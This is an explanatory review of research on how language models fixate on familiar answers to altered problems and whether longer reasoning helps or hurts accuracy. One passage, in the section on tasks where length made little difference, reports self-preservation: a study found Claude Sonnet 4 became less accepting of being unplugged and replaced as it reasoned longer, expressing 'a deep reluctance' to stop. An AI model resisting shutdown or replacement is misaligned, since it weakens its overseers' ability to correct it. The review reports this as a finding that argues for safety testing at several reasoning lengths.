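1. *Selection.* They started with 226,814 structured patient descriptions from an existing dataset, which gives the probability of each candidate disease. They kept only those in which the correct diagnosis and its closest rival were less than 0.5% apart, so that no model could succeed just by naming the likelier disease.
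2. *Conversion.* A language model turned each list of symptoms and past illnesses into a description in the patient's own voice.
3. *Rewriting.* A language model picked out the phrase that pointed most clearly to the original disease and not to its rival. It then took a comparable fact from the dataset's list of typical signs of the rival, and rewrote only the sentence that contained the phrase.
4. *Checking.* Three models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged every changed case. A pair stayed in if at least two of them agreed that the text supported the new diagnosis.

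Four doctors, each with more than eight years of experience, then checked 1,500 of the pairs against seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the edit was minimal and the diagnoses appropriate. They answered yes to all seven for 96.1% of the pairs.

These checks are less strict than they sound, because the judges saw the intended answer and were asked whether it was "plausible and likely", not whether it was the best diagnosis. That difference matters for the young smoker, who has a family history of collapsed lung and could still have one himself. A real doctor would order a scan instead of deciding from the description. Chen and colleagues report no scores for doctors who took the test without knowing the answers, so it is unclear how many doctors would also have repeated the old diagnosis.

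The three judges were also among the models tested, but this doesn't seem to have helped them much. GPT-5 diagnosed both cases correctly in only 16% of the pairs, although it had helped to approve them. We would expect a model to accept a diagnosis when someone proposes it but fail to reach it alone if the model was stuck on its first idea, or if the description fitted both diseases.

### The trap rate

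The main measure, the trap rate, is the share of pairs in which the model repeats its original diagnosis for the changed case, counting only pairs whose original case it diagnosed correctly. Suppose a model takes 1,000 pairs and solves 800 of the original cases. If it repeats the original diagnosis in 480 of those 800 pairs, its trap rate is 60%. The other 320 can still include errors. For example, the model might give the correct new diagnosis in 240 of them and name a third disease in 80. The measure leaves out the 200 pairs whose original case the model got wrong, because it had no correct diagnosis to carry over to the changed case.

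The table divides the results this way. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy figures Chen and colleagues report, and some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Type | Original cases solved | Changed case: old diagnosis (trap rate) | Changed case: new diagnosis | Changed case: anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
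| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 48% | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| GLM-4.6 | Open | 40% | 48% | 28% | 24% |
| QwQ-32B | Open | 41% | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| Qwen3-14B | Open | 44% | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 41% | 43% | 28% | 29% |
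| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 41% | 54% | 29% | 18% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | Medical | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |
| Lingshu-32B | Medical | 28% | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Lingshu-7B | Medical | 15% | 37% | 21% | 42% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | Medical | 7% | 44% | 18% | 38% |

Every model found the new diagnosis in less than a third of the changed cases, and most repeated the old one in about half. Special training in medicine did not prevent this error, and a medical model, Baichuan-M2, had the highest trap rate in the table. But all 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so these rates apply to an earlier generation of models.

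The low scores on the original cases weaken the test. Passing the original case is supposed to show that the model has the relevant knowledge, but the best models passed only about half of them, probably because the researchers had chosen cases with two close candidates. Some of those passes must have been lucky. A model that cannot tell a collapsed lung from an embolism, and always answers "collapsed lung", will solve the original case in the example and get the altered one wrong. The test would then mistake a lack of knowledge for fixation. Running the same pair in reverse, with the embolism as the original, would expose such a model.

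### Do stronger priors bring stronger blindness?

Chen and colleagues sum up their results as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They argue that larger models learn the typical pattern of each disease so well that they become overconfident and overlook evidence against it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more of the original cases than the other models did, and both had trap rates above 50%. If they are right, the error passes the persistence test, and models differ from chess players, because familiar solutions blocked stronger players less.

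The same paper reports no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness, which doesn't fit well with the idea that scaling makes the problem worse. Results within model families are mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, the trap rate fell from 54% with 14 billion parameters to 43% with 32 billion, and stayed at 43% with 235 billion. In the Lingshu family, it rose from 37% in the smaller model to 54% in the larger one.

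A low trap rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is flexible. The smaller Lingshu model has the lowest trap rate in the table, but it found the new diagnosis no more often than the larger Lingshu model. It avoided the trap mostly by naming an unrelated disease. Similarly, GPT-5's trap rate is nine points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but the two models found the new diagnosis equally often, and Claude's other errors were more scattered.

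Across all 15 models, accuracy on the original cases has a correlation of about 0.5 with wrongly giving the original diagnosis for the altered case, and about 0.4 with finding the new diagnosis. Both figures are uncertain with so few models, but together they suggest that more accurate models are less likely to name a third disease, and so more likely to give either the original diagnosis or the new one, rather than becoming worse at noticing the changed detail.

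Each model is also scored on a different set of pairs, those whose original case it solved. GPT-5's trap rate is based on about 2,900 pairs and Llama3-Med42's on about 350. If the additional cases GPT-5 solved have more tempting traps, its rate will be higher for that reason alone. Scoring every model only on pairs whose original case they all solved would be fairer, but with models this weak, few pairs would remain.

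It isn't clear that priors in the ordinary sense are involved. The selection step removed cases in which one disease was much more likely, so a model that repeats the old diagnosis is not just betting on the more common illness. It may be responding to the rest of the description, nearly all of which still comes from a patient with the original disease. But Chen and colleagues found that some diseases, including pneumonia, produced high trap rates in almost every model. They suggest that models have learned to associate pneumonia with very general symptoms. A direct test of their slogan would measure how strongly each model favours the old diagnosis before it sees the decisive detail, then check whether the models with the strongest preference are the least likely to change their diagnosis when they see it.

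The models' written reasoning gives some idea of how they went wrong. In over 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive detail. In 43% it mentioned the detail but gave it too little weight, and in 22% it explained the detail away. GPT-5 sorted the errors into these groups itself, and human experts confirmed part of the sorting. Failure to notice the detail explains little about the largest group, since the model had written the detail down.

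The researchers built a system around Qwen3-32B to address both problems. It has to list the patient's symptoms before it settles on a disease, look up evidence that separates the candidates, and mark down any diagnosis whose expected signs are missing. It solved 69% of the original cases, against 40% for Qwen3-32B alone, and its trap rate was 34%, against 43%. But it had stored lessons from 853 practice cases with known answers, and most of the gain was in ordinary accuracy. It found the new diagnosis in 35% of the changed cases that counted. An existing system in which several copies of a model debate the case did equally well on that measure, though it solved only 30% of the original cases.

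### Questions on which doctors also went wrong

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents M-ARC, a smaller medical test that has a human baseline and is designed around the Einstellung effect. Each of its 100 multiple-choice questions suggests a routine answer but contains a fact that rules it out. In one, a patient born without a brain takes a drug that prevents clotting, which usually makes doctors think of bleeding in the brain.

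The odd detail is deliberate, because bleeding in the brain is impossible when the brain is absent. Other questions give a test result just past the usual threshold for treatment, along with a reason the threshold does not apply. In 53 of the 100 questions, one option is to ask for more information.

Five doctors averaged 66%. The best models tested, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored 52% and 48%. In a question about measuring blood pressure, o1 claimed that special cuffs exist for taking it on the forehead. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI families. Meta's Llama 3.1 was an exception, which Kim and colleagues think may be because they used a compressed version of the largest model. The overall pattern looks more like the chess players' results than like a blindness that grows with model size.

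The doctors' mistakes allow a rough version of the direction test. There were 20 questions that most of the doctors got wrong. Over 15 attempts at each, DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of them and consistently wrong on eight, so it shared some of the doctors' mistakes but not all. The study included five doctors and no medical students for comparison, so it can't show whether experience made any of these questions harder.

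M-ARC also does not pair its questions with ordinary versions, so it cannot show whether a wrong answer comes from a habit, a gap in knowledge or a reluctance to ask for more information. The researchers tried to limit gaps in knowledge by keeping only questions that at least two of three doctors thought reasonable for a medical graduate. They acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the test measures the Einstellung effect in particular.

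In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) reran M-ARC on 61 newer models, which averaged 36.8%. That average includes models with as few as 3 billion parameters, so it is a poor guide to how the best ones perform. When they shuffled the answer options, Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points, compared with 2 points when they repeated the test in the same order. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by 5 points when the order changed. Some answers therefore depend on an option's position in the list, which has nothing to do with medical habits, and a gap of a few points between two models on this test means very little.

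### Word puzzles and sums

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) looked for the Einstellung effect using the "connecting walls" from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort 16 clues into four groups of four. Some clues seem to belong to several groups, much as "plate" suggested baseball to the fans in Wiley's experiment. The paper concluded that the models of the time were fixated by these misleading clues. Those models are now several generations old. A failure to solve a wall is also hard to interpret, because the solver may be stuck on a false group or may not know the true one. Comparing each wall with a version that has no misleading clues would help to distinguish these two causes.

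The study closest to Luchins's water jugs is the weakest. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment in which people fill in a missing number. To solve 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, they have to add up the left side and subtract 3, but in 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ? the sevens cancel and they only need to add 5 and 9. Someone who has just done several problems of the first kind may keep adding everything up and miss the shortcut.

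Haq and colleagues gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models six problems of each kind, with and without problems of the other kind first. Practice on the longer problems lowered performance on the shortcut problems only once, when the smallest model went from one correct answer to none. When the models reasoned step by step, they took three steps on every kind of problem in every order, which the researchers interpret as a mental set. But a mental set is an effect of earlier problems, and the earlier problems didn't change the number of steps here, so the models were following the prompt.

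The answer key printed in the paper also contains three mistakes. For example, it gives 15 as the missing number in 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, when the answer is 16. Two of the mistakes are in the six shortcut problems and one is in the six longer ones, so a model that got every sum right would score four on the first set and five on the second. GPT-4o got those same scores when it reasoned step by step, so it may have made no errors.

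### A dog with five legs

The starkest results come from tests with pictures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one countable feature in familiar images. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed a piece from the starting position on a chessboard. Then they asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

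Five leading models from early 2025 answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the animals with an extra leg, they averaged 2.1%, and 94% of their wrong answers were the normal number of legs. GPT-5, the strongest of the newer models that the researchers added, was right about the legs 4.8% of the time. It scored 85% on the chess pieces, compared with 44% for the best of the first five models, or 51% when that model could use tools to crop and enlarge the picture. Progress on one kind of altered picture evidently doesn't always carry over to another, and models released since then may perform differently.

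People could count the legs almost perfectly after looking for two seconds. The error therefore fails the direction test, although it resembles a proofreader missing a misprint.

Models' mistakes on altered optical illusions are closer to a human failing. In one famous drawing, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The researchers made versions in which the two circles differ in size. GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered at least 90% of the questions about genuine illusions correctly and at most 12% of those about the altered ones. A person who had read about the illusion might make the same mistake by recalling the trick instead of comparing the circles. However, the researchers did not compare people who knew the illusions with people who didn't.

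The altered pictures give better evidence than the medical pairs that larger models have stronger priors. Vo and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of two open families on the whole set of pictures. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model gave the expected but wrong answer 68% of the time and the smaller one 53%, compared with 72% and 59% for Pixtral. Accuracy differed little with size, falling by about three points in the Qwen family and rising by one and a half in Pixtral. As in the medical test, the larger models were not much worse overall, but their errors were more often the predictable ones. Training mattered more than size. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters but whose developers had trained it to count, was right about the legs 74% of the time.

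Vo and colleagues also tested whether models fail to detect the extra leg or detect it but ignore it. They trained a simple classifier on the output of a small open model's image component. The classifier could tell five-legged animals from four-legged ones 95% of the time, but the complete model did no better than guessing and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the language component overrides what the image component has detected.

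This is some of the best evidence about causes from any paired test, but it has gaps. The classifier may have detected traces of the editing that added the leg, rather than the leg itself. The complete model was also right only 66% of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five. Nobody has strong expectations about rectangles, so part of the model's trouble was that it could not count well.

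In one experiment, researchers showed o4-mini labelled examples of normal and five-legged animals and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The model then gave the normal number only 13% of the time, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3% because most of its new answers were also wrong. The same help raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 10% to 61%, so that model could do the task and had been relying on prior knowledge of the animals.

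### Memory, careless reading or an assumed mistake

Suppose a model is given a riddle in which a surgeon, who is a boy's father, refuses to operate because the boy is his son, and is asked how this is possible. The well-known version doesn't mention the surgeon's sex, and its answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If the model gives that answer to the altered riddle, a paired test will detect the mistake but not its cause. The model may have recalled the famous answer or overlooked the words "who is a boy's father". It may also have processed those words, treated them as the user's misquotation, and answered the riddle the user probably meant.

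An error on an altered problem is a counterpart of the Einstellung effect only if it comes from memory of the familiar version. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes such failures partly to memorising problems that appear often in training, and they mention that models also cope badly with unfamiliar versions of simple mathematics problems. With riddles and textbook problems, though, the model may well have treated the change as a mistake and silently corrected it, which is often what a user wants. The medical pairs are less open to this explanation, because a past blood clot is an ordinary fact in a patient's history and no reader would take it for a typing error. A five-legged dog is more like the riddle. When the researchers showed o4-mini correctly labelled pictures of such animals, it sometimes doubted the labels.

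Instructions can help separate the explanations. Vo and colleagues told models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the picture, which should help if the models had detected the change but treated it as an error. Accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. It rose by less than three points when the models were told to check their answers, which should catch careless mistakes. Neither explanation accounts for much of the failure on pictures, unless the models repeat the same careless mistakes when they check.

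Models also make such errors when they have no memory of a famous subject to rely on. In another of the picture tests, the researchers drew new grids in which the number of marks in each square followed a regular pattern, except in one square. Models counted the marks in that square correctly 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers matched the pattern around it. They could not have memorised these grids, so the number they expected must have come from the picture itself. The same may be true of the medical cases, where the rest of the description still suggests the old diagnosis. To find out, researchers would need to alter obscure problems as well as famous ones and check whether models fail equally often on both, which would show that fame is not the cause.

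A trap rate also can't show how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers chose every case to contain a trap. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet their questions in real life. If one patient in a hundred had a misleading history of this kind, a model with a trap rate of 50% would repeat the wrong diagnosis for at most about five patients in a thousand. Whether that is acceptable depends on the disease, since missing some conditions, such as pulmonary embolism, can be fatal.

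## Experiments that change how long a model reasons

Tests with altered problems identify models that settle too soon on a familiar answer. People also make the opposite mistake of reasoning themselves out of a good first answer. This is easier to study in a language model than in a person because researchers can give one model the same question many times and vary how much it writes before it answers. The model doesn't remember its earlier attempts, so practice and boredom cannot affect the results.

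"Overthinking" has two meanings in this research. A model may write a thousand tokens to reach an answer it could have given at once, which wastes time and money. It may also reason its way to a wrong answer that it would have avoided by stopping earlier. Only this loss of accuracy counts as inverse scaling and resembles a golfer playing worse when she attends to her swing.

### Requested length and natural length

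Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine reasoning models: three Claude models from Anthropic, three o-series models from OpenAI, and three open models (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B). They varied reasoning length in two ways.

In the requested-length design, the researchers gave the model a budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt, added a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told it in capital letters to use every token. For a budget of zero, they switched reasoning off. OpenAI's models only offered low, medium and high settings, so they always reasoned at least a little. Larger budgets produced longer reasoning, but the two were only loosely related.

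In the natural-length design, the prompt asked for step-by-step analysis and set no budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the answers varied in length because the model's output is partly random. The researchers ranked each model's five answers to a question from shortest to longest, then compared accuracy across the five ranks. Each rank contains one answer to every question, so hard questions are not overrepresented among the long answers. This avoids the problem that probably made slow chess moves look worse than fast ones.

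### Counting an apple and an orange

In the simplest task, models had to count two things. In an example from Gema and colleagues, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are exactly a Red Delicious and a Navel. The question is how many fruits you have, and the answer is two. The researchers wrote 2,500 such questions, each with one to five irrelevant mathematical statements.

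With little or no reasoning, models got nearly all of these right. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% in both designs. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell further, from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractors, but only in the natural-length design. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 hardly changed in either design, perhaps partly because it wrote less than the other two.

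The fall in accuracy from 70% to 30% is the study's most striking result, but it should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers ran a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, which may be less reliable than the original. Even its shortest answers were wrong 30% of the time, so much of its trouble with these questions did not depend on length.

The models' written reasoning suggests how the errors arose. A model would start on the irrelevant probability, consider the simple answer, and then return to the probability. Gema and colleagues think the models were trying to use all the information in the prompt. That is sensible for ordinary exam questions, where the numbers given are usually relevant.

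Some distractors did little harm. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points when the distractors were remarks about cognitive biases, philosophical musings about the fruit, or claims that most models agree with a user who says there are four items. Accuracy did not fall on a set of school mathematics problems with irrelevant facts added, but those facts were easier to dismiss and the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens. To lower accuracy by much, a distractor apparently has to look like a harder problem that the model could work on.

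Snippets of Python code were one such distractor, and they lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% when it had to reason at length. OpenAI's models improved with longer reasoning on the same questions, but still scored lower than Claude Opus 4 did after its decline. Claude Opus 4 is therefore the better choice for this task, even though longer reasoning makes it less accurate.

The problem appears to have been shrinking within the Claude family. In the mathematical version, longer reasoning made Claude Sonnet 3.7 less accurate with just one distractor, but it made the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 less accurate only with several. Under the persistence test, this is evidence against the error persisting.

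### Trivial questions that sound like famous paradoxes

The reasoning also showed that a question's wording led models to misjudge how hard it was. To test this, Gema and colleagues wrote 812 trivial questions that sound like well-known puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n people share a birthday, and the correct answer to "How many rooms are there?" is one.

Models often began by noting that the question resembled the Birthday Paradox, then applied the mathematics of the real paradox. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In the requested-length design, adding irrelevant puzzles to the question tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. The puzzles seem to have helped by making the famous wording harder to recognise, although irrelevant material had made models less accurate on the fruit questions.

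If that explanation is right, the error resembles the Einstellung effect more than a golfer's overthinking, and a larger budget just lets the model carry out the familiar solution. But the question about rooms is odd enough that a model might also take it for a misquotation, as with the altered surgeon riddle.

### Grades and study hours

In another task, models had to predict a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10 from facts such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. The researchers used 500 students from a public dataset. Study time was by far the best predictor of the real grades, with a correlation of 0.73.

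With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study time fairly closely. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Tiredness plausibly leads to bad marks, and a model that reasons for longer has more time to develop that explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also got worse in the requested-length design, while Qwen3-32B improved and the other models showed no clear trend. Most trends in the natural-length design were flat or unclear. DeepSeek-R1's average error is hard to interpret because the model sometimes gave the student's identification number instead of a grade, which is a far larger error than any misjudgement about sleep would cause.

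Longer reasoning is an obvious remedy for overreliance on priors, and here it did make the model rely less on its prior. But the prior was correct, and the model had no evidence to replace it with.

All the models made better predictions when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades. With these examples to check against, longer reasoning no longer made predictions worse, except in o3-mini. The models looked for the most similar students among the examples and started from their grades.

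### Tasks on which length made little difference

Longer reasoning did little harm on most existing tests. Three models showed no real decline on four sets of school arithmetic problems, including the set with irrelevant facts.

The same three models were also tested on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. As they reasoned for longer, all three got better at copying a sentence without correcting its mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4 also improved at using redefined symbols, while the OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stayed about level. On Memo Trap, which asks for an unfamiliar ending to a famous phrase, the OpenAI models improved. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on it with reasoning on than with it off, but further reasoning made no difference. Hindsight Neglect and the logical deduction task were close to solved at every reasoning length.

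On these tasks, then, longer reasoning usually did no harm, and where a memorised answer competed with an instruction, it more often helped.

Gema and colleagues also gave the models 15 groups of questions about attitudes that matter for AI safety, which had no right answers in the usual sense. In a typical question from one group of 953, the model read that its developers had built a better assistant and would unplug it, and was asked whether it was okay with that. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with reasoning off and 47% with the most reasoning. With more reasoning, the rate rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek-R1. When Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned more, it wrote of "a deep reluctance" to stop interacting with people, though it often questioned whether such a preference was real.

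Most of the other groups showed flat or unclear trends. The change in Claude Sonnet 4 is therefore not wasted effort and does not correspond to a human error, but it is a good reason to run safety tests at several reasoning lengths. With reasoning off, this model would have looked more accepting than it was with full-length reasoning.

### Confusion or length?

The results of the two designs differ most on logic puzzles. The researchers used 200 puzzles that require combining clues to work out, for example, the designer's position in a row. All nine models were less accurate in their longer answers in the natural-length design, but in the requested-length design, accuracy mostly rose with the budget for the three Claude models and o3-mini. The table summarises the main tasks.

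| Task | When researchers requested more reasoning | When answers were naturally longer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Worse in all three Claude models; better in Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and o4-mini; little or no clear change in the rest | Worse in all except o3 and o3-mini |
| Counting, Python distractors | Worse in the Claude models and Qwen3-32B; better in the OpenAI models; level in the rest | Worse in Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; little or no clear change in the rest |
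| Grades, no examples | Worse in four models, better in one, unclear in the rest | Mostly flat or unclear |
| Grades, with examples | Level in all but o3-mini | Level in all but o3-mini |
| Logic puzzles | Mostly better in the Claude models and o3-mini; flat or unclear in the rest | Worse in all nine |

Gema and colleagues compared the shortest and longest solutions to the puzzles. Models worked through the clues systematically in the short ones, but in the long ones they often tried every possible arrangement and doubted deductions they had already made. The researchers conclude that models are bad at deciding for themselves how long to reason, and suggest that an explicit budget may make their reasoning more disciplined.

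A simpler explanation is that an early mistake causes both the long reasoning and the wrong answer. A model that makes a false deduction early on will soon run into a contradiction, go back and try other arrangements, and it may well give a wrong answer after writing a great deal.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the natural-length design could be. Suppose a model gets confused in 20% of its attempts at any question. Confused attempts are always longer than the others and are wrong half the time, while the other attempts are always right. The model's overall accuracy is 90%. If we rank five attempts at each question by length, the shortest is almost never a confused one. The longest is confused whenever any of the five is, which happens 67% of the time (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>), so about 34% of the longest attempts are wrong. Accuracy appears to fall from nearly 100% to 66% as reasoning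 gets longer, even though the extra length caused none of the errors.

The requested-length design would show no decline for this imaginary model, because the experimenter chooses the budget before the model starts, so confused attempts cannot collect at one end of the scale. If accuracy still falls, something about the request must have caused it. The decline that all the models showed on the logic puzzles vanished when the researchers set the length, so confusion probably caused most of it, as well as at least part of DeepSeek-R1's collapse on the counting questions. The Claude models' decline on the counting questions appeared in both designs, and is the best evidence in the study that asking for more reasoning can lower accuracy.

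Telling a model to use 16,000 tokens can change more than the length of its reasoning, though. The model might infer that the question is harder than it looks and search for a difficulty. The researchers partly addressed this with a third design, which gave the model a budget but said it did not need to use all of it. The Claude models still got worse at counting, so the order to use every token was not the whole cause. In the grades task, the newer Claude models declined less with this gentler wording.

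Other findings about long answers fit the confusion account. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) notes that shorter answers are more accurate on average. It also cites research in which answers grew longer mainly because models revised themselves, and the number of times they wrote "Wait" rose with length. A model revises when something seems to be wrong. But the paper also mentions cases in which a model had the right answer, kept reasoning, and changed to a wrong one, and in those cases the additional reasoning did cause the error.

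### Stopping a model partway

A more direct test is to interrupt the reasoning at a fixed point and make the model answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about what characters in a story believe. In the hardest set, HiToM, some characters deceive others, and a question can involve several layers of belief, such as what Anne thinks Ben thinks Carla believes.

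Qwen3-8B scored 56% on HiToM with reasoning off and 48% with it on. When the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens, it scored 71%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 84% at its lowest effort setting to 69% at its highest. On two other sets of questions about beliefs, desires and emotions, the effort setting made almost no difference.

These effects are large, and they come from experiments in which the researchers controlled the reasoning. However, the standard settings limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens, so a model that was still reasoning when it reached the limit might never have given an answer. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly where such a limit would fall in English text. If the limit was cutting off answers, interrupting the model earlier would raise its score by letting it answer, whatever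 the quality of its reasoning. Gong and colleagues interpret the decline as a failure of slow thinking in social situations. They may be right, but until someone repeats the test with a much higher limit, part of the decline could be due to output being cut off before the model answered.

### Longer answers are less consistent

The Einstellung effect and strong priors should lead a model to give the same wrong answer repeatedly, while a model that loses track of its reasoning should give different wrong answers across attempts.

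Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this difference. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that comes from consistently leaning towards a wrong answer, and variance is the part that comes from answers differing between attempts. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if a model repeats the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

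The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions and programming, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. When they sorted the questions by average reasoning length, errors were least consistent on the questions with the longest reasoning. They acknowledge that harder questions take longer, so this comparison cannot show that longer reasoning caused the inconsistency. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* similarly argues that the experiments are not enough to establish the paper's conclusion.

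To hold the question constant, they then divided a model's attempts at each science question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors in the longer half were much less consistent, but its accuracy was about the same. This is milder than what Gema and colleagues found on the logic puzzles, where naturally longer answers were also less accurate. When Hägele and colleagues gave models larger reasoning budgets, errors became slightly *more* consistent. Once again, answers look worse when they are naturally long but not when the extra length is requested, as we would expect if confusion makes answers long.

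The measure is easy to misread because it is a ratio. Suppose a model's error consists of 20 units of bias and 10 of variance, and an improved version cuts the bias to 5 but leaves the variance unchanged. Total error halves, yet incoherence doubles from 33% to 67%. A model's score can therefore rise because it makes fewer consistent mistakes, even if it is no more muddled than before. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, complains that the paper and its publicity blur this technical meaning of incoherence with the everyday one.

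The distinction is still useful in practice, because asking the same model several times and combining the answers removes many scattered errors but does not correct a mistake the model always makes. Hägele and colleagues found that combining answers did reduce incoherence. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that extra computation helps when it produces different lines of thought and the system can reliably choose between them, not simply because the reasoning is longer. Without these conditions, extra computation can lower accuracy and make results more variable.

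### What easy questions cost

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured wasted effort and lost accuracy on the same questions. It tested 33 models on 133 easy mathematics problems and 1,327 other easy questions from 72 subjects. One question asked how many centimetres there are in a one-metre steel rod. A second set contained hard puzzles and competition mathematics. Some models can run with reasoning on or off, so the same model can be compared in both modes.

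| Model | Easy questions, reasoning off | Easy questions, reasoning on | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Hard questions, reasoning off | Hard questions, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | 6.9% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 14.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 18.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 32.1% | 58.3% |

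Reasoning improved performance by between one and five percentage points in these four models, although the paper's summary says that models often overthink the simplest questions "without improving performance". The gain is small for 1,600 tokens of reasoning about a steel rod, and most users would rather have the answer at once. But the researchers had picked these questions because a model without reasoning answered them correctly eight times out of eight, so reasoning had much more room to lower performance than to raise it.

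The main score for the easy questions can make reasoning seem to reduce accuracy, because it penalizes correct answers for the reasoning tokens used. A correct answer earns full marks with no reasoning tokens, 0.8 with 200, and nothing with 1,000 or more. Qwen3-235B's score therefore drops from 96.7 with reasoning off to 14.6 with it on, even though the model answers a larger share of the questions correctly.

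Much of the wasted reasoning is related to superficial features of a question. Models wrote more when the answer was a number, even if it was a simple fact. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. This resembles the fruit questions, but here the extra length was mostly harmless.

Telling the Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their reasoning on easy questions by 23% and left their accuracy unchanged at 96.7%. On hard questions, it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Aggarwal and colleagues found some questions on which a model reached the right answer, then kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one, and they confirmed these cases with 128 attempts per model. But the averages show that on easy questions, reasoning prevents more errors than it causes in this way.

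### Six biases in decisions

Many psychologists think that biases such as anchoring come from fast, intuitive judgement, and that deliberate thought can correct them. If a model's reasoning works like human deliberation, longer reasoning should reduce its biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases.

Each scenario had a plain version and one designed to trigger the bias, for instance by mentioning an irrelevant number. Models answered each version ten times on a 7- or 11-point scale. Kraishan scored the shift between the two average answers as a fraction of the scale. A positive score means the model moved in the direction people usually do. On an 11-point scale, a score of +0.16 is a shift of about one and a half points. The table gives the average scores across seven models from four families.

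| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move an estimate towards a number they have just seen | +0.163 | Human direction in every model |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or losses | −0.336 | Reliably reversed |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than equal gains | −0.586 | Reversed in every model, but scenarios disagree |
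| Confirmation | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | Reversed in every model, but not reliably across scenarios |
| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a failing course they chose earlier | −0.070 | Reversed in every model, but not reliably across scenarios |
| Availability | Judge likelihood by how easily examples come to mind | −0.035 | No clear effect |

Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning. Their scores were on average 0.031 further from zero, a small difference that could easily be chance. Reasoning for longer did not reliably reduce the size of the bias in any model. The extra reasoning therefore mostly did not help, but there is little evidence that it made decisions worse.

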